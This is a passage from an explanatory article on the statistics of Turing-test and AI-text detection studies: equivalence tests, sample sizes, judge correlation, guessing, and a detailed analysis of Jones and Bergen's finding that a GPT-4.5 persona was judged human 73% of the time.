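2. Take as the null hypothesis that the true rate is outside the margin. This reverses the burden of proof, so that a small or careless study now counts against the machine.
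3. Test whether the observed rate is significantly above 45%. Subtract 45% from it and divide by the standard error. The answer must be greater than 1.645, which a true rate of 45% would produce only 5% of the time.
4. Test in the same way whether the observed rate is significantly below 55%. This time the answer must be less than −1.645.
5. Conclude that the rate is equivalent to 50% only if both tests succeed.

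Suppose judges pick the machine in 510 of 1,000 independent comparisons. That rate, 51%, is 6 points above 45% and 4 points below 55%. The standard error is 1.58 points, so the test statistics are 6 ÷ 1.58 = 3.8 and −4 ÷ 1.58 = −2.5, and both tests succeed. If judges pick the machine in 51 of 100 comparisons, the rate is the same but the standard error is 5 points, so the statistics are 1.2 and −0.8, and both tests fail.

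A quicker way to reach the same result is to calculate a 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either way, and check that all of it is within the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% risk of error. It runs from 48.4% to 53.6% for the 1,000 comparisons and from about 34% to 63% for the Finnish test, so the Finnish result would count as equivalent only with a margin of about 16 points or more.

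Researchers can run a significance test and an equivalence test on the same data. The Finnish result is inconclusive with a margin of 5 or 10 points, because it is neither significantly different from 50% nor equivalent to it. Restrepo Echavarría's result is significantly different from 50% and not equivalent to it. A rate of 52% from 10,000 independent judgements would be both significantly different and equivalent, because the difference would be real but smaller than 5 points.

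*BEAGLE* (2026) reports an equivalence test on a program that imitates beginners learning to write code. Seventy-one people watched replays of code being written, one at a time, and classified each as the work of a real student or an AI. They answered "real student" for 62.2% of the students' replays and 56.6% of the program's. Their sensitivity (d') was 0.15, within the equivalence margin of ±0.3 that the researchers had set. The larger of the test's two p-values was 0.038, so the researchers concluded that the replays were equivalent.

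That margin is fairly wide. By the earlier formula, a d' of 0.3 corresponds to about 58% accuracy in a paired test, and it is only slightly below the 0.34 for GPT-4 in 2024. Evidence that d' is below 0.3 shows that any difference is hard to see, but judges might still be right more than half the time.

### How many judgements are enough?

The number depends mainly on the margin. The web calculator *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion* uses a standard formula, which has a simple form when the true rate is exactly 50%:

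**n = 0.25 × ((1.645 + 1.282) ÷ margin)²**

The 0.25 is p(1 − p) for a rate of 50%, and 1.645 is the cut-off from the two tests. The 1.282 gives the study 80% power, which means that a perfect imitator would have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence. It would miss 20% of the time, 10% by scoring too low and 10% by scoring too high. The formula gives these results:

| Margin | True rates that count as equivalent | Independent judgements needed |
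|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 48% to 52% | 5,353 |
| 5 points | 45% to 55% | 857 |
| 10 points | 40% to 60% | 215 |
| 15 points | 35% to 65% | 96 |
| 25 points | 25% to 75% | 35 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed. Testing a machine that is good but not perfect also takes more judgements, because its true rate is closer to one edge of the margin. For a true rate of 52% and a margin of 5 points, the calculator's formula gives about 2,400 judgements, which is a cautious figure in this case.

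For imitation tests, it makes more sense to base the margin on how often judges could be right before the difference mattered than on the size of the study. A margin of 10 points allows them to be right almost 60% of the time, which is about the accuracy estimated for GPT-4's judges in a paired test. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect that their study has enough power to detect. That rule would give a study the size of the Finnish one a margin of about 25 points, wide enough to treat GPT-4.5's 73% as equivalent to 50% and almost wide enough to include ELIZA's rate.

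In a single-witness test, researchers have to compare the machine's success rate with the human rate, which is also an estimate. According to Lakens's table, if both rates are near 50%, showing that they are within 5 points of each other takes about 1,713 verdicts on machines and the same number on humans. If researchers compared the machine's rate with 50% instead, GPT-4's result from 855 games in 2023 would pass as within 5 points of the target, even though the human witnesses did much better.

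### Several judgements from the same judge

These numbers assume that the judgements are independent. In practice one judge often makes many of them, and some judges are better than others. A hundred verdicts from one very good judge reveal a lot about that person but little about judges in general. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r**

Here m is the number of judgements per judge, and r is the correlation between two judgements by the same judge. If r is 0, knowing whether one judgement was right doesn't help predict whether the same judge's next one will be. If r is 1, each judge is always right or always wrong. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative.

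Suppose 100 judges make 10 judgements each, and r is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 1,000 judgements are worth about 526 independent ones. That is too few for a margin of 5 points, although 1,000 judgements from 1,000 different people would be enough.

Even a small correlation can change a conclusion. The participants in *BEAGLE* made 852 judgements, or 12 each. With an r of 0.02, the design effect would be 1.22. If the variance of d' increased by the same factor, the p-value would rise from 0.038 to about 0.054, and the test would no longer show equivalence.

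Judgements can also be related because they concern the same material. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with the help of a chatbot, after warning half of them that a detection tool would scan their work. Tabach then asked 251 judges which piece in each pair was "written by a human". In 1,999 comparisons, the judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time. Both writers had used AI, so this isn't a machine's success rate, but the same statistics apply. Tabach's test, which treats the comparisons as independent, gives a p-value of 0.0002.

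However, each writer's work appeared in about 190 comparisons. If two or three of the warned writers happened to have a more natural style, that alone might explain the result. Taking m as 190 and r as 0.02 gives a design effect of about 4.8, so the comparisons would be worth about 420 independent ones, and 54% would not differ significantly from 50%. This calculation is rough because each comparison involves two writers, but it shows why adding judges can't make up for having too few writers.

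Most of the studies that Ramos reviewed pool all the judgements and don't report how accurate each person was, so a reader can't work out r. Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size when calculating confidence intervals. This is equivalent to assuming that r is 1, and it makes the intervals very wide if each person judged many items. Of the 34 intervals, 25 included 50%. Some of those probably did so because there was too little data, so they are weak support for the review's conclusion that people generally do no better than chance.

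### Reporting the best of many prompts

A machine's success rate will also tend to be too high if researchers try many prompts and report only the best. Suppose they test 45 prompts in 50 games each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 40%. The standard error for each is about 7 points, so some will score higher than others by luck. The best of the 45 will typically score about 55%, which makes the machine seem to have passed.

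More games per prompt reduce the problem. With 855 games for each of the 45 prompts, the best would typically score only about 44%. So luck can explain little of the 49.7% scored by Dragon, the best of the 45 combinations Jones and Bergen tried in 2023.

A safer approach is to choose the prompt in one experiment and measure its success rate in another, with new judges. Jones and Bergen in effect did this when they reused Dragon in 2024. Segersven and Henttonen avoided the problem by using one model-written prompt in every game.

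## If the rate is 50%, are the machine and the human indistinguishable?

Even if a very large experiment has established that a machine's true success rate in a paired test is 50%, the machine need not be a perfect imitator. A perfect imitator would score 50% against any judge, but at least four situations produce that figure. Suppose 1,000 people each read two restaurant reviews, one by a person and one by a machine, and say which is the person's.

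- The reviews do not differ, because the machine is a perfect imitator.
- The reviews differ, but the judges miss it. Perhaps the machine never mentions the price, and no judge thinks of looking for that.
- The judges guess. The machine's reviews may be easy to spot, but the judges earn a fixed fee and click at random.
- Good and misled judges cancel out. Half of them recognise the machine's favourite phrases, while the other half take its deliberate spelling mistakes as proof of a human.

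The machine and the human are strictly indistinguishable only if the reviews do not differ. In the other three cases, a better judge, or the same judge with a hint or a reason to try, would beat 50%. Collecting more judgements of the same kind can't show which of the four explanations is right, because the true rate is 50% in all of them.

Very short outputs can carry little information about their source. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 647 raters saw pairs of decisions from economic games, one made by a person and one by a language model. People sometimes chose each of the available options, so a single decision revealed little, and in most of the games raters did no better than chance at recognising the model's. They did slightly better, at 56%, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player either cooperates or betrays the other. The model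 always cooperated and people sometimes did not. If people betrayed the other player 40% of the time, even an ideal rater would be certain only in those cases and would have to guess in the rest, for an accuracy of 70%.

When the raters also saw a written justification for each decision, they did better than chance in every game but one. So a rate near 50% for the decisions alone is weak evidence of how well the model imitates people when it has more to write.

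### When good and misled judges cancel out

If half of the 1,000 judges are right 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the first 500 make 400 correct picks and the other 500 make 100. That makes 500 correct picks, so the machine's success rate is exactly 50%, yet none of the judges performs at chance. Even the misled judges can tell the two kinds of review apart, but they attach the labels the wrong way round, and some feedback might be enough to correct them.

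Researchers can't see this cancelling if each judge gives only one verdict, but they can see it clearly if each judges ten pairs. A person who guesses gets eight or more right about 5% of the time, and two or fewer right equally often. In the mixed group, about 34% of judges would get eight or more right and another 34% would get two or fewer. Researchers can therefore check for cancelling by looking at the spread of individual scores.

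Items can cancel out in an average, as cues did in the Finnish test. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort portraits into real photographs and images from the generator Midjourney. Their average accuracy was 54%, but accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. Each of the 120 images received about 39 judgements, so luck alone would have produced a range from roughly a third to three quarters. The actual range was wider, so evidently some pictures contained helpful cues and others misleading ones. Pavão had also picked the most realistic of several attempts for each generated image, so the title's "not able" is hard to accept as a general statement about AI images.

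### How guessing pulls the rate towards 50%

A judge guesses, in the sense that matters here, if their verdict has nothing to do with who is human. They might click at random or always choose the witness on the left. With random seating, the machine wins half of these judges' games. If g is the share of judges who guess, then:

**observed rate = g/2 + (1 − g) × attentive judges' rate**

Suppose attentive judges mistake the machine for the human only 30% of the time, but half of all the judges guess. The observed rate is then half of 50% plus half of 30%, or 40%, which makes the machine seem more humanlike than the attentive judges found it. Guessing also lowers rates above 50%, so a rate of 70% among attentive judges would appear as 60%.

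An equivalence test does not correct for judges who guess. If three quarters of the judges guess and the rate among the attentive ones is 30%, the overall rate is 45%, the edge of the 5-point margin. With slightly more guessing and enough judgements, the machine would pass the equivalence test, and the narrow confidence interval would make the result look very secure.

One can reverse the formula to recover the attentive judges' rate:

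**attentive judges' rate = (observed rate − g/2) ÷ (1 − g)**

The difficulty is that g is usually unknown.

### What a manipulation check can rule out

A manipulation check is an easy case that researchers include to show that the judges could detect a difference if there was one. Jones and Bergen (2026) included ELIZA for this purpose in their paired test, published as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Hardly anyone should mistake such a simple program for a person after asking it a few questions, so if ELIZA had also scored 50%, the obvious explanation would have been that the judges were not trying.

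The check also limits g, the share of judges who were guessing. If every attentive judge caught ELIZA, its successes would all come from guesses, and its success rate would be g/2. If ELIZA fooled some attentive judges, g would have to be less than twice its success rate. That rate was about 23%, so at most about 46% of the judges in those games were guessing.

If some judges are attentive, the formula gives exactly 50% overall only if those judges also average 50%, so guessing by the others can't be the whole explanation for that rate. Guessing matters more when the rate is close to 50% but not equal to it. If 46% of the judges were guessing, an observed rate of 46% could mean that the attentive judges averaged about 43%.

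However, people who try hard with an easy opponent may give up and guess when they face a difficult one, so g can be higher in the games that matter. An easy check also can't show whether judges are missing a subtle difference or whether good and misled judges are cancelling each other out, because a judge can catch ELIZA just by noticing replies that make no sense. A more demanding check would use a machine that a capable judge can identify perhaps 70% of the time.

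### Separating the text from the judge

To find out whether judges are missing something, researchers need evidence about the outputs that doesn't come from those judges. Qiwei Zhao and colleagues aim to provide it in *Beyond pass or fail*. They distinguish encoding, the information in a text about who produced it, from readout, the judge's use of that information. A success rate of 50% could occur because the text lacks this information or because the judge fails to use it.

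The researchers used Strange Stories, a psychological test that asks what characters were thinking or doing in short stories about lies, irony, persuasion and misunderstandings. People, GPT-4 and GPT-5 answered questions on eight stories, and the researchers kept only the correct answers so that judges couldn't identify a source by its mistakes. They then paired human and machine answers to the same story, which gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

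The judges were 3,824 people recruited online, who each saw one pair. Half had to find the human's answer and half the AI's, and everyone then explained their choice. The researchers gave the models the same tasks, with GPT-4 judging the GPT-4 pairs and GPT-5 judging the GPT-5 pairs.

To measure the information in the text, Zhao and colleagues scored every answer on 12 features that the judges had mentioned in their explanations, including length, typing errors, redundancy, punctuation and conversational tone. A simple statistical classifier used a weighted sum of the differences between the two answers in each pair to predict which was human. It was right for 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5's answers were closer to people's, but these features were still enough to identify the human answer in most pairs.

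The human judges extracted much less. The table gives their sensitivity (d') alongside that of the models:

| Judge | Task | d' for GPT-4's answers | d' for GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Find the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People | Find the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 or GPT-5 | Find the AI's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| GPT-4 or GPT-5 | Find the human's answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

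Zhao and colleagues calculated d' as the difference between two z-scores, without the division by √2 that the usual formula for paired tests requires. The accuracy for each d' is therefore the share of the bell curve to the left of d'/2, and the √2 formula would give figures that are too high. People were right about 75% and 71% of the time with GPT-4's answers, and 65% and 55% with GPT-5's. GPT-5 itself was right about 85% of the time, and probably more often, because the correction for perfect scores lowers d' when there are so few verdicts on each pair.

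GPT-5's answers could be told apart from people's, even though its success rate was about 45% when people looked for the human's answer, a rate usually taken to mean that a machine is nearly indistinguishable from a person. The classifier and GPT-5 easily told the same answers apart, so people's low accuracy came mostly from missing differences that were there. People were also about 10 points more accurate when they looked for the AI's answer in a pair than when they looked for the human's, although the two tasks are logically the same. If the answers had been truly identical, the wording could not have affected accuracy.

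The researchers also estimated which features had influenced the judges. With GPT-4, people relied on length, which was a useful cue because its answers were longer. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but judges still gave considerable weight to length and made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which had become more informative. When asked to find the AI's answer, frequent chatbot users used these newer cues and did better. As a judge, GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI's or the human's, and so did much worse than chance at finding the human's.

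This experiment has limits. The classifier learned from labelled examples and the people did not, so its accuracy indicates how much detectable difference there was, but is not a fair target for an untrained reader. GPT-5 may have had an advantage in recognising its own style. Nobody had told the models to imitate a person, and a model with a prompt like Dragon's might leave fewer traces. Because each person judged only one pair, the data can't show whether everybody did slightly better than chance or a few judged well and the rest guessed.

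### Indistinguishable to whom?

If one judge can easily identify a text that baffles another, a claim that a machine is indistinguishable from a human has to specify the judge. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, show how much the choice of judge can matter. They paid people to read articles one at a time and label each as human or AI. Half of the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half after being given the same titles and subtitles.

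Four of the readers seldom or never used language models for writing. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, which gives a d' of only about 0.1. A fifth reader, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background. On the same 60 articles, these five experts labelled 93% of the AI articles as AI and only 3% of the human ones, which gives a d' of about 3.3.

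An experimenter who had recruited only the first four readers would probably have concluded that people can't recognise AI articles. Those four were quite confident. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words the models overused. The four also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse was true.

But expertise can go out of date. One expert who had caught 93% of the machine's articles in one batch caught only 17% in the next, which were written by OpenAI's o1-pro. o1-pro used more contractions and slang, and this reader took informality as a sign of human writing. When Russell and colleagues told o1-pro to avoid the clues the experts had listed, the same reader caught none of its articles. The other four experts still caught at least 87% each.

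The majority vote of the five experts was wrong on only one of 300 articles, better than any of them managed alone. Pooling can also reveal information that individuals barely detect. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be right 68% of the time and a majority of 25 about 85%. But if a popular but false cue leaves each judge right only 40% of the time, a majority of five will be right just 32% of the time. Voting doesn't help the evenly divided judges described earlier, whose majority would be wrong as often as right.

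Pooling has helped less in everyday use. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members discuss whether pictures and videos are real. In some posts the submitter already knows the answer, and a program publishes the community's verdict after 12 hours. The community was right in 72% of 285 such posts, while individual comments that gave reasons were right 66% of the time, a small gap for samples of this size. Accuracy was higher, at 85%, for posts with at least four reasoned comments, but there were only 27 of them.

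Forum members took a third of the real items for AI but missed only a fifth of the AI items, and they became more suspicious of real items over the year. Elmas also found that 4% of individual comments traced an item to its source, compared with 21% of the program's summaries of community discussions. A group can therefore succeed because one member finds the original photograph, even if nobody could have told whether the picture was AI by looking at it.

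Reviews find that people are close to chance on average. Accuracy in the 30 studies that Ramos reviewed ranged from 28% to 100%, but most results were near 50%. Text was the hardest to judge, with only 2 of 24 estimates clearly above 50%, compared with 3 of 7 for images and all 3 for voices. These averages are compatible with some readers being excellent judges. If 10% of readers were right 95% of the time and everyone else guessed, overall accuracy would be 54.5%. Most of the studies reported only pooled results, which would not reveal such readers.

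Some studies in the review also suggest that ordinary people can do better when they have a reason to look. In one small study of 21 participants, people warned that their conversation partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned. Formal training seems to help less than experience. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which training raised people's accuracy with GPT-3 text to only about 55%.

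Some of the evidence on skilled judges is weaker. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news texts and found that people who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35). But about 98% of the texts were machine-written, so anyone generally suspicious would have scored well. The correlation may reflect readiness to answer "machine" more than skill at telling machine text from human text.

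Machines are now among the best judges of text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 language models the same 860 documents and asked whether a human or an AI had written the prose. GPT-4o (2024) was right 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) 94%. The human and AI documents were almost indistinguishable to GPT-4o, but the newer models could usually tell them apart. Some of the documents may have been in the newer models' training data, but accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower on stories published after the models' training ended.

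On a larger collection, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the entirely AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. Older models have been less accurate with speech. The nine that Li and colleagues tried as judges of their recorded conversations averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people.

A good detector can also fail, and its failure is no more conclusive than a person's. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Pangram, a commercial detector, identified 97% of the texts that models wrote from a prompt, but only 3% of those from models that had been fine-tuned (trained further for the task). The fine-tuned texts may have contained hardly any trace of their origin, or Pangram may have been unable to recognise the traces they did contain. One judge who reliably succeeds shows that two sources differ, but showing that they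 do not differ would require ruling out every possible judge. An experiment can therefore establish only that particular judges, with particular material and a given amount of time, could not tell the sources apart.

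## What does a rate above 50% mean?

In a paired test, guessing would give a success rate of 50%, and so would a perfect imitation. A rate reliably above 50% means that the judges picked up on a real difference between the machine and the people and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Some researchers call such a result an unusually convincing pass, while others take it as a sign of a flawed experiment. Their disagreement is mostly about Jones and Bergen's paired Turing test, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

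### The experiment behind the 73%

Jones and Bergen first reported the experiment in a 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal version of May 2026 adds a replication with longer conversations.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, who received a flat fee. Each played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge questioned a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the human, how confident they were and why. Judges did not find out whether they were right. After exclusions, 1,023 rounds remained, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

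Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B with two prompts each. The plain prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and supplied background such as recent news and the instructions given to human players. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses slang and doesn't try very hard. Jones and Bergen had chosen this character and these two models in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. They then measured the success rates in a separate experiment, so the reported rates weren't simply the best of many attempts. The baselines were ELIZA and GPT-4o with the plain prompt.

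| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69.2%) | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
| LLaMA, persona | 49 of 108 (45.4%) | 90 of 139 (64.7%) | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
| LLaMA, plain | 14 of 53 (26.4%) | 33 of 70 (47.1%) | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 18 of 65 (27.7%) | 32 of 76 (42.1%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 20 of 73 (27.4%) | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
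| GPT-4o, plain | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 18 of 71 (25.4%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance. The main one was that the machines with the persona would pass, meaning that their success rates would not be significantly below 50%. A bolder one was that they would score significantly above 50%. GPT-4.5 did so in both groups, but LLaMA did so only on Prolific. ELIZA, the manipulation check, scored significantly below 50% in both groups.

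Without the persona, GPT-4.5's rate dropped from 73% to 36%, and neither group of judges chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose ELIZA.

The replication gave 205 people from Prolific fifteen minutes per game and did not let them stop early. The median conversation was nearly three times as long, at 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the replication used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games (59.3%), LLaMA in 84 of 151 (55.6%) and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (16.8%).

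This is much weaker evidence of a rate above 50%. GPT-5's p-value was 0.023, but it rose to 0.05, the usual threshold, after a correction for running several tests. It is also unclear whether the extra time helped the judges, because the leading model had changed as well. LLaMA allows a fairer comparison, and its rate on Prolific fell from 65% to 56%, though a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

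### Is LLaMA's 56% above 50%?

In the five-minute games, judges chose LLaMA over the human 56% of the time. In the pooled count, this is just significantly above 50% by the usual 5% threshold, although UC San Diego's news release describes the result as "statistically indistinguishable from the humans it was compared against". If the true rate were 50%, the standard error over 247 games would be √(0.25 ÷ 247), or 3.18 percentage points. The observed rate is 6.3 points above 50%, which is 1.97 standard errors and gives a p-value of 0.049.

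But this result is very fragile. An exact calculation, instead of a bell-curve approximation, gives a p-value of about 0.056. Both methods also assume that all 247 games were independent. No judge met LLaMA with the persona more than once, but people played four games each as witnesses, so some probably faced it repeatedly. A design effect of just 1.013 would raise the approximate p-value to 0.05.

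The result doesn't show that LLaMA's rate was close to 50% either. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 61%, so an equivalence test would succeed only with a margin of almost 12 points.

A bigger problem is that the 56% combines two groups with different results. Undergraduates chose LLaMA 45% of the time and Prolific workers 65%, a gap that would arise by chance in about two of every thousand experiments. The combined figure depends on how many of each the researchers recruited. It would have been about 49% if undergraduates had judged four fifths of the games, and about 61% if Prolific workers had.

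Interpreting the groups separately makes more sense. On Prolific, LLaMA's rate was clearly above 50%, with a 95% interval of 57% to 73%. Among undergraduates, the interval was 36% to 55%, so the true rate could be above or below 50%. Jones and Bergen count the undergraduate result as a pass because it was not significantly below 50%, but judges may well have been able to identify the real student more than half the time.

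Jones and Bergen suggest that undergraduates did better because they had more in common with their witnesses and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. The two groups also had human witnesses from different populations, which may explain part of the gap.

### The case for calling it a stronger pass

Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a machine could meet their main criterion because the judges were guessing. They propose a rate significantly above 50% as a stronger test that avoids this problem, though they know of nobody who has required it for passing.

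Guessing pulls every rate towards 50%, so it cannot produce a rate of 73%. ELIZA's score implies that at most about 46% of the judges in its games were guessing. If that many guessed in GPT-4.5's games, the other judges must have chosen it about 93% of the time to bring the overall rate to 73%. The real share of guessers was probably smaller, but any correction for them would raise GPT-4.5's rate. A small sample doesn't favour the machine either, because it makes a significant result harder to get.

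Jones and Bergen write that "the logic of the Turing test is one of indistinguishability", but a perfect imitator would fail their stronger test because its true rate is exactly 50%. More games would only bring its score closer to 50%. A rate above 50% is strong evidence that people will take the machine for a human, and equally strong evidence that its output differs from human output.

### The case for calling it a faulty experiment

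Avraham Rahimov, Orel Zamler and Amos Azaria take the opposite view in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*. They argue that a machine can score at most 50%, so a higher score shows that the researchers did not run the experiment correctly.

They raised this objection to the earlier single-witness test. It fails there because GPT-4 scored lower than the real humans, as Jones and Bergen reported. The objection is more serious for the paired test, where GPT-4.5 scored higher than the real humans.

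The argument correctly assumes that a perfect imitator cannot exceed 50%, but its conclusion follows only if no imperfect imitator can either. That would be true if judges always made the best use of the evidence, because a judge with no useful evidence can toss a coin and be right half the time. But judges can do worse than a coin if they have false beliefs about how people and machines write.

Suppose judges believe that only humans write in slang. The machine uses slang in 90% of its games and people use it in 44% of theirs. A judge picks whichever witness uses slang, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. The machine wins outright when it uses slang and the person doesn't, which happens in 90% × 56%, or 50.4%, of games. In another 45.2% the witnesses are alike in this respect, and the machine wins half of those by luck. The total is 50.4% + 22.6%, or 73%. In general, with this kind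 of judge:

**success rate = 1/2 + (machine's rate of using the cue − people's rate of using it) ÷ 2**

In this imaginary experiment, the judges' beliefs are mistaken, and those beliefs are part of what a Turing test is supposed to investigate. The experiment itself is sound, since the researchers can seat the witnesses at random and everyone can understand the rules and do their best.

Even if the general argument fails, this experiment could still be faulty, and Rahimov and colleagues have specific complaints about it. Participants did not take a quiz on the instructions or earn a bonus for correct verdicts. They switched between judging and being judged, after receiving the instructions for both roles together, which may have confused them. Only about three quarters of the judges recognised ELIZA.

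Confusion about the task can't easily explain the 73%. Some judges may have misunderstood and picked the witness they thought was the *machine*. But if fewer than half of them did this, it would move the observed rate closer to 50% without pushing it to the other side. ELIZA's results suggest that at most 23% of judges did.

A technical fault that favoured machines in general can't explain GPT-4.5's rate above 50% either. All six machines used the same software and played against people from the same pool, but the four without the persona scored between 22% and 38%. GPT-4.5's rate therefore depended on how it behaved with the persona.

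Rahimov and colleagues also say that judges became worse at spotting the machine over successive rounds, which would be odd in a well-run test. Jones and Bergen found that accuracy varied significantly with the number of games a judge had completed among Prolific participants, but not among undergraduates. GPT-4.5 scored well above 50% in both groups, so a change in accuracy over rounds is unlikely to explain its 73% success rate.

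The lack of a bonus is harder to dismiss. A judge with nothing at stake may go with a first impression, such as "this one sounds like a teenager", rather than guess at random or think up a difficult question. If most judges share the same mistaken impression, low effort can push the rate above 50%. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether incentives would make judges more discriminating. If they did, the 73% would still be a correct measurement of how casual judges behave, but a weaker guide to how people with a reason to be careful would behave.

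### Why did anyone choose ELIZA?

Rahimov and colleagues take ELIZA's 23% as evidence that the test environment was "problematic and unrepresentative". The rate does seem high for such a simple program. Jones and Bergen accept that some judges may have been gullible or inattentive, but they also read the judges' reasons and found that many had chosen ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One judge wrote "they were sarcastic" and another "I don't think AI would be so rude".

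This is a believable explanation. People who have used modern chatbots expect a machine to be polite and helpful, and ELIZA is neither. It would also help explain why GPT-4o, a much more capable system, did no better with the plain prompt. But Jones and Bergen don't say how many of the 31 judges who chose ELIZA gave such reasons, so we can't tell how much of the 23% came from bad reasoning and how much from inattention.

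ELIZA's score doesn't undermine GPT-4.5's 73% in either case. If some judges were inattentive, GPT-4.5's rate among the attentive ones was above 73%. If judges reasoned badly, they made the same mistake with ELIZA as with GPT-4.5, though to a lesser degree, by expecting machines to have a certain manner and taking its absence as a sign of a human.

### Being chosen and being indistinguishable

The two sides are discussing different properties. One is being chosen as the human, which depends on what judges believe. The other is being indistinguishable from humans, which means that the machine's output has the same distribution as people's, whoever is judging. The two are easy to confuse because judges choose a perfect imitator exactly as often as they choose the real person. A machine chosen 73% of the time is distinguishable from humans, even though judges usually take it for the human, because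 they would choose an indistinguishable machine only 50% of the time.

A wax apple may be redder and shinier than most of the real apples in a bowl, and someone asked to pick out a real one might choose it for that reason. The wax apple has then succeeded as a fake, even though it can be told apart from the real apples.

Similarly, judges can *distinguish* two sources without being able to *identify* them. Jones and Bergen's judges could not identify the human when GPT-4.5 was the opponent, but their verdicts still separated the two sources fairly well. Reversing every verdict would have made 73% of them correct. The corresponding d' is √2 × z(27.2%), or about −0.86, compared with about 1.0 for ELIZA. The judges therefore separated GPT-4.5 from people almost as sharply as they did ELIZA, but they usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human.

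*Beyond pass or fail* shows this more directly, because the researchers measured the texts as well as the verdicts. When GPT-4 had to pick out the human's answer, it chose its own about 70% of the time, even though a simple classifier could almost always tell the two apart.

Zhao and colleagues explained this by comparing the features judges relied on with those that really differed between the sources. On a measure of whether judges used the informative features, GPT-4 scored 0.84 and people 0.82. On a second measure, which also counted whether they linked each feature to the right source, people scored 0.70 and GPT-4 scored −0.76. GPT-4 had used an informative feature, length, but linked it to the wrong source. When people judged the same pairs, they took GPT-4's answer for the human's only about 29% of the time. The success rate for the same texts can therefore be well above 50% with one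 judge and well below it with another.

A machine can also have a 50% rate and still be distinguishable from a human. Based on the rates in the table, a program that used GPT-4.5 with the persona in 39% of its games and with the plain prompt in the other 61% would win almost exactly 50% of them. Jones and Bergen write that a machine with a 50% rate in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a human, but this one would be distinguishable in both of its modes, because judges would usually reject the plain version and usually prefer the persona to the real person.

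Jones and Bergen acknowledge that, in one sense, models that perform significantly differently from humans might have failed a test of indistinguishability, even if the difference is in the models' favour. They respond that humans differ from one another too.

### How one character can beat a varied group of people

According to Jones and Bergen, judges compare each witness with their expectations of how humans and AIs behave. A machine can then outscore real people by fitting judges' expectations of humans better than real people do, or by defying judges' expectations of AIs.

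The judges' behaviour is consistent with this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for a verdict were the witness's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Bergen says in UC San Diego's release that the models were winning because they made mistakes like a human would. A judge who expects AI to be formal, tireless and well informed has little reason to suspect a witness who comes across as an uninterested teenager writing in slang.

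Real people vary more than the persona does. The Prolific participants had an average age of 39. A 45-year-old who answers in complete, correctly punctuated sentences may look more like a chatbot than the persona does. Another witness may be charming and funny, and a third may give only short replies such as "good" and "not much". To score above 50%, the persona only has to beat these witnesses on average.

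Suppose every witness has a fixed position on the judges' scale of humanness, and the higher one always wins. GPT-4.5 with the persona would then score 73% if it seemed more human than 73% of the people it met. If its performance varied from game to game as much as people vary among themselves, its average position would have to be above about 80% of people to get the same score. A person at the same point on the scale would score just as well against other people, so a 73% score does not mean that GPT-4.5 seemed more human than every person.

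This explanation can hold even if the randomisation was sound. Random pairing gives each machine a fair sample of the available people, but those people may still be bad at seeming human.

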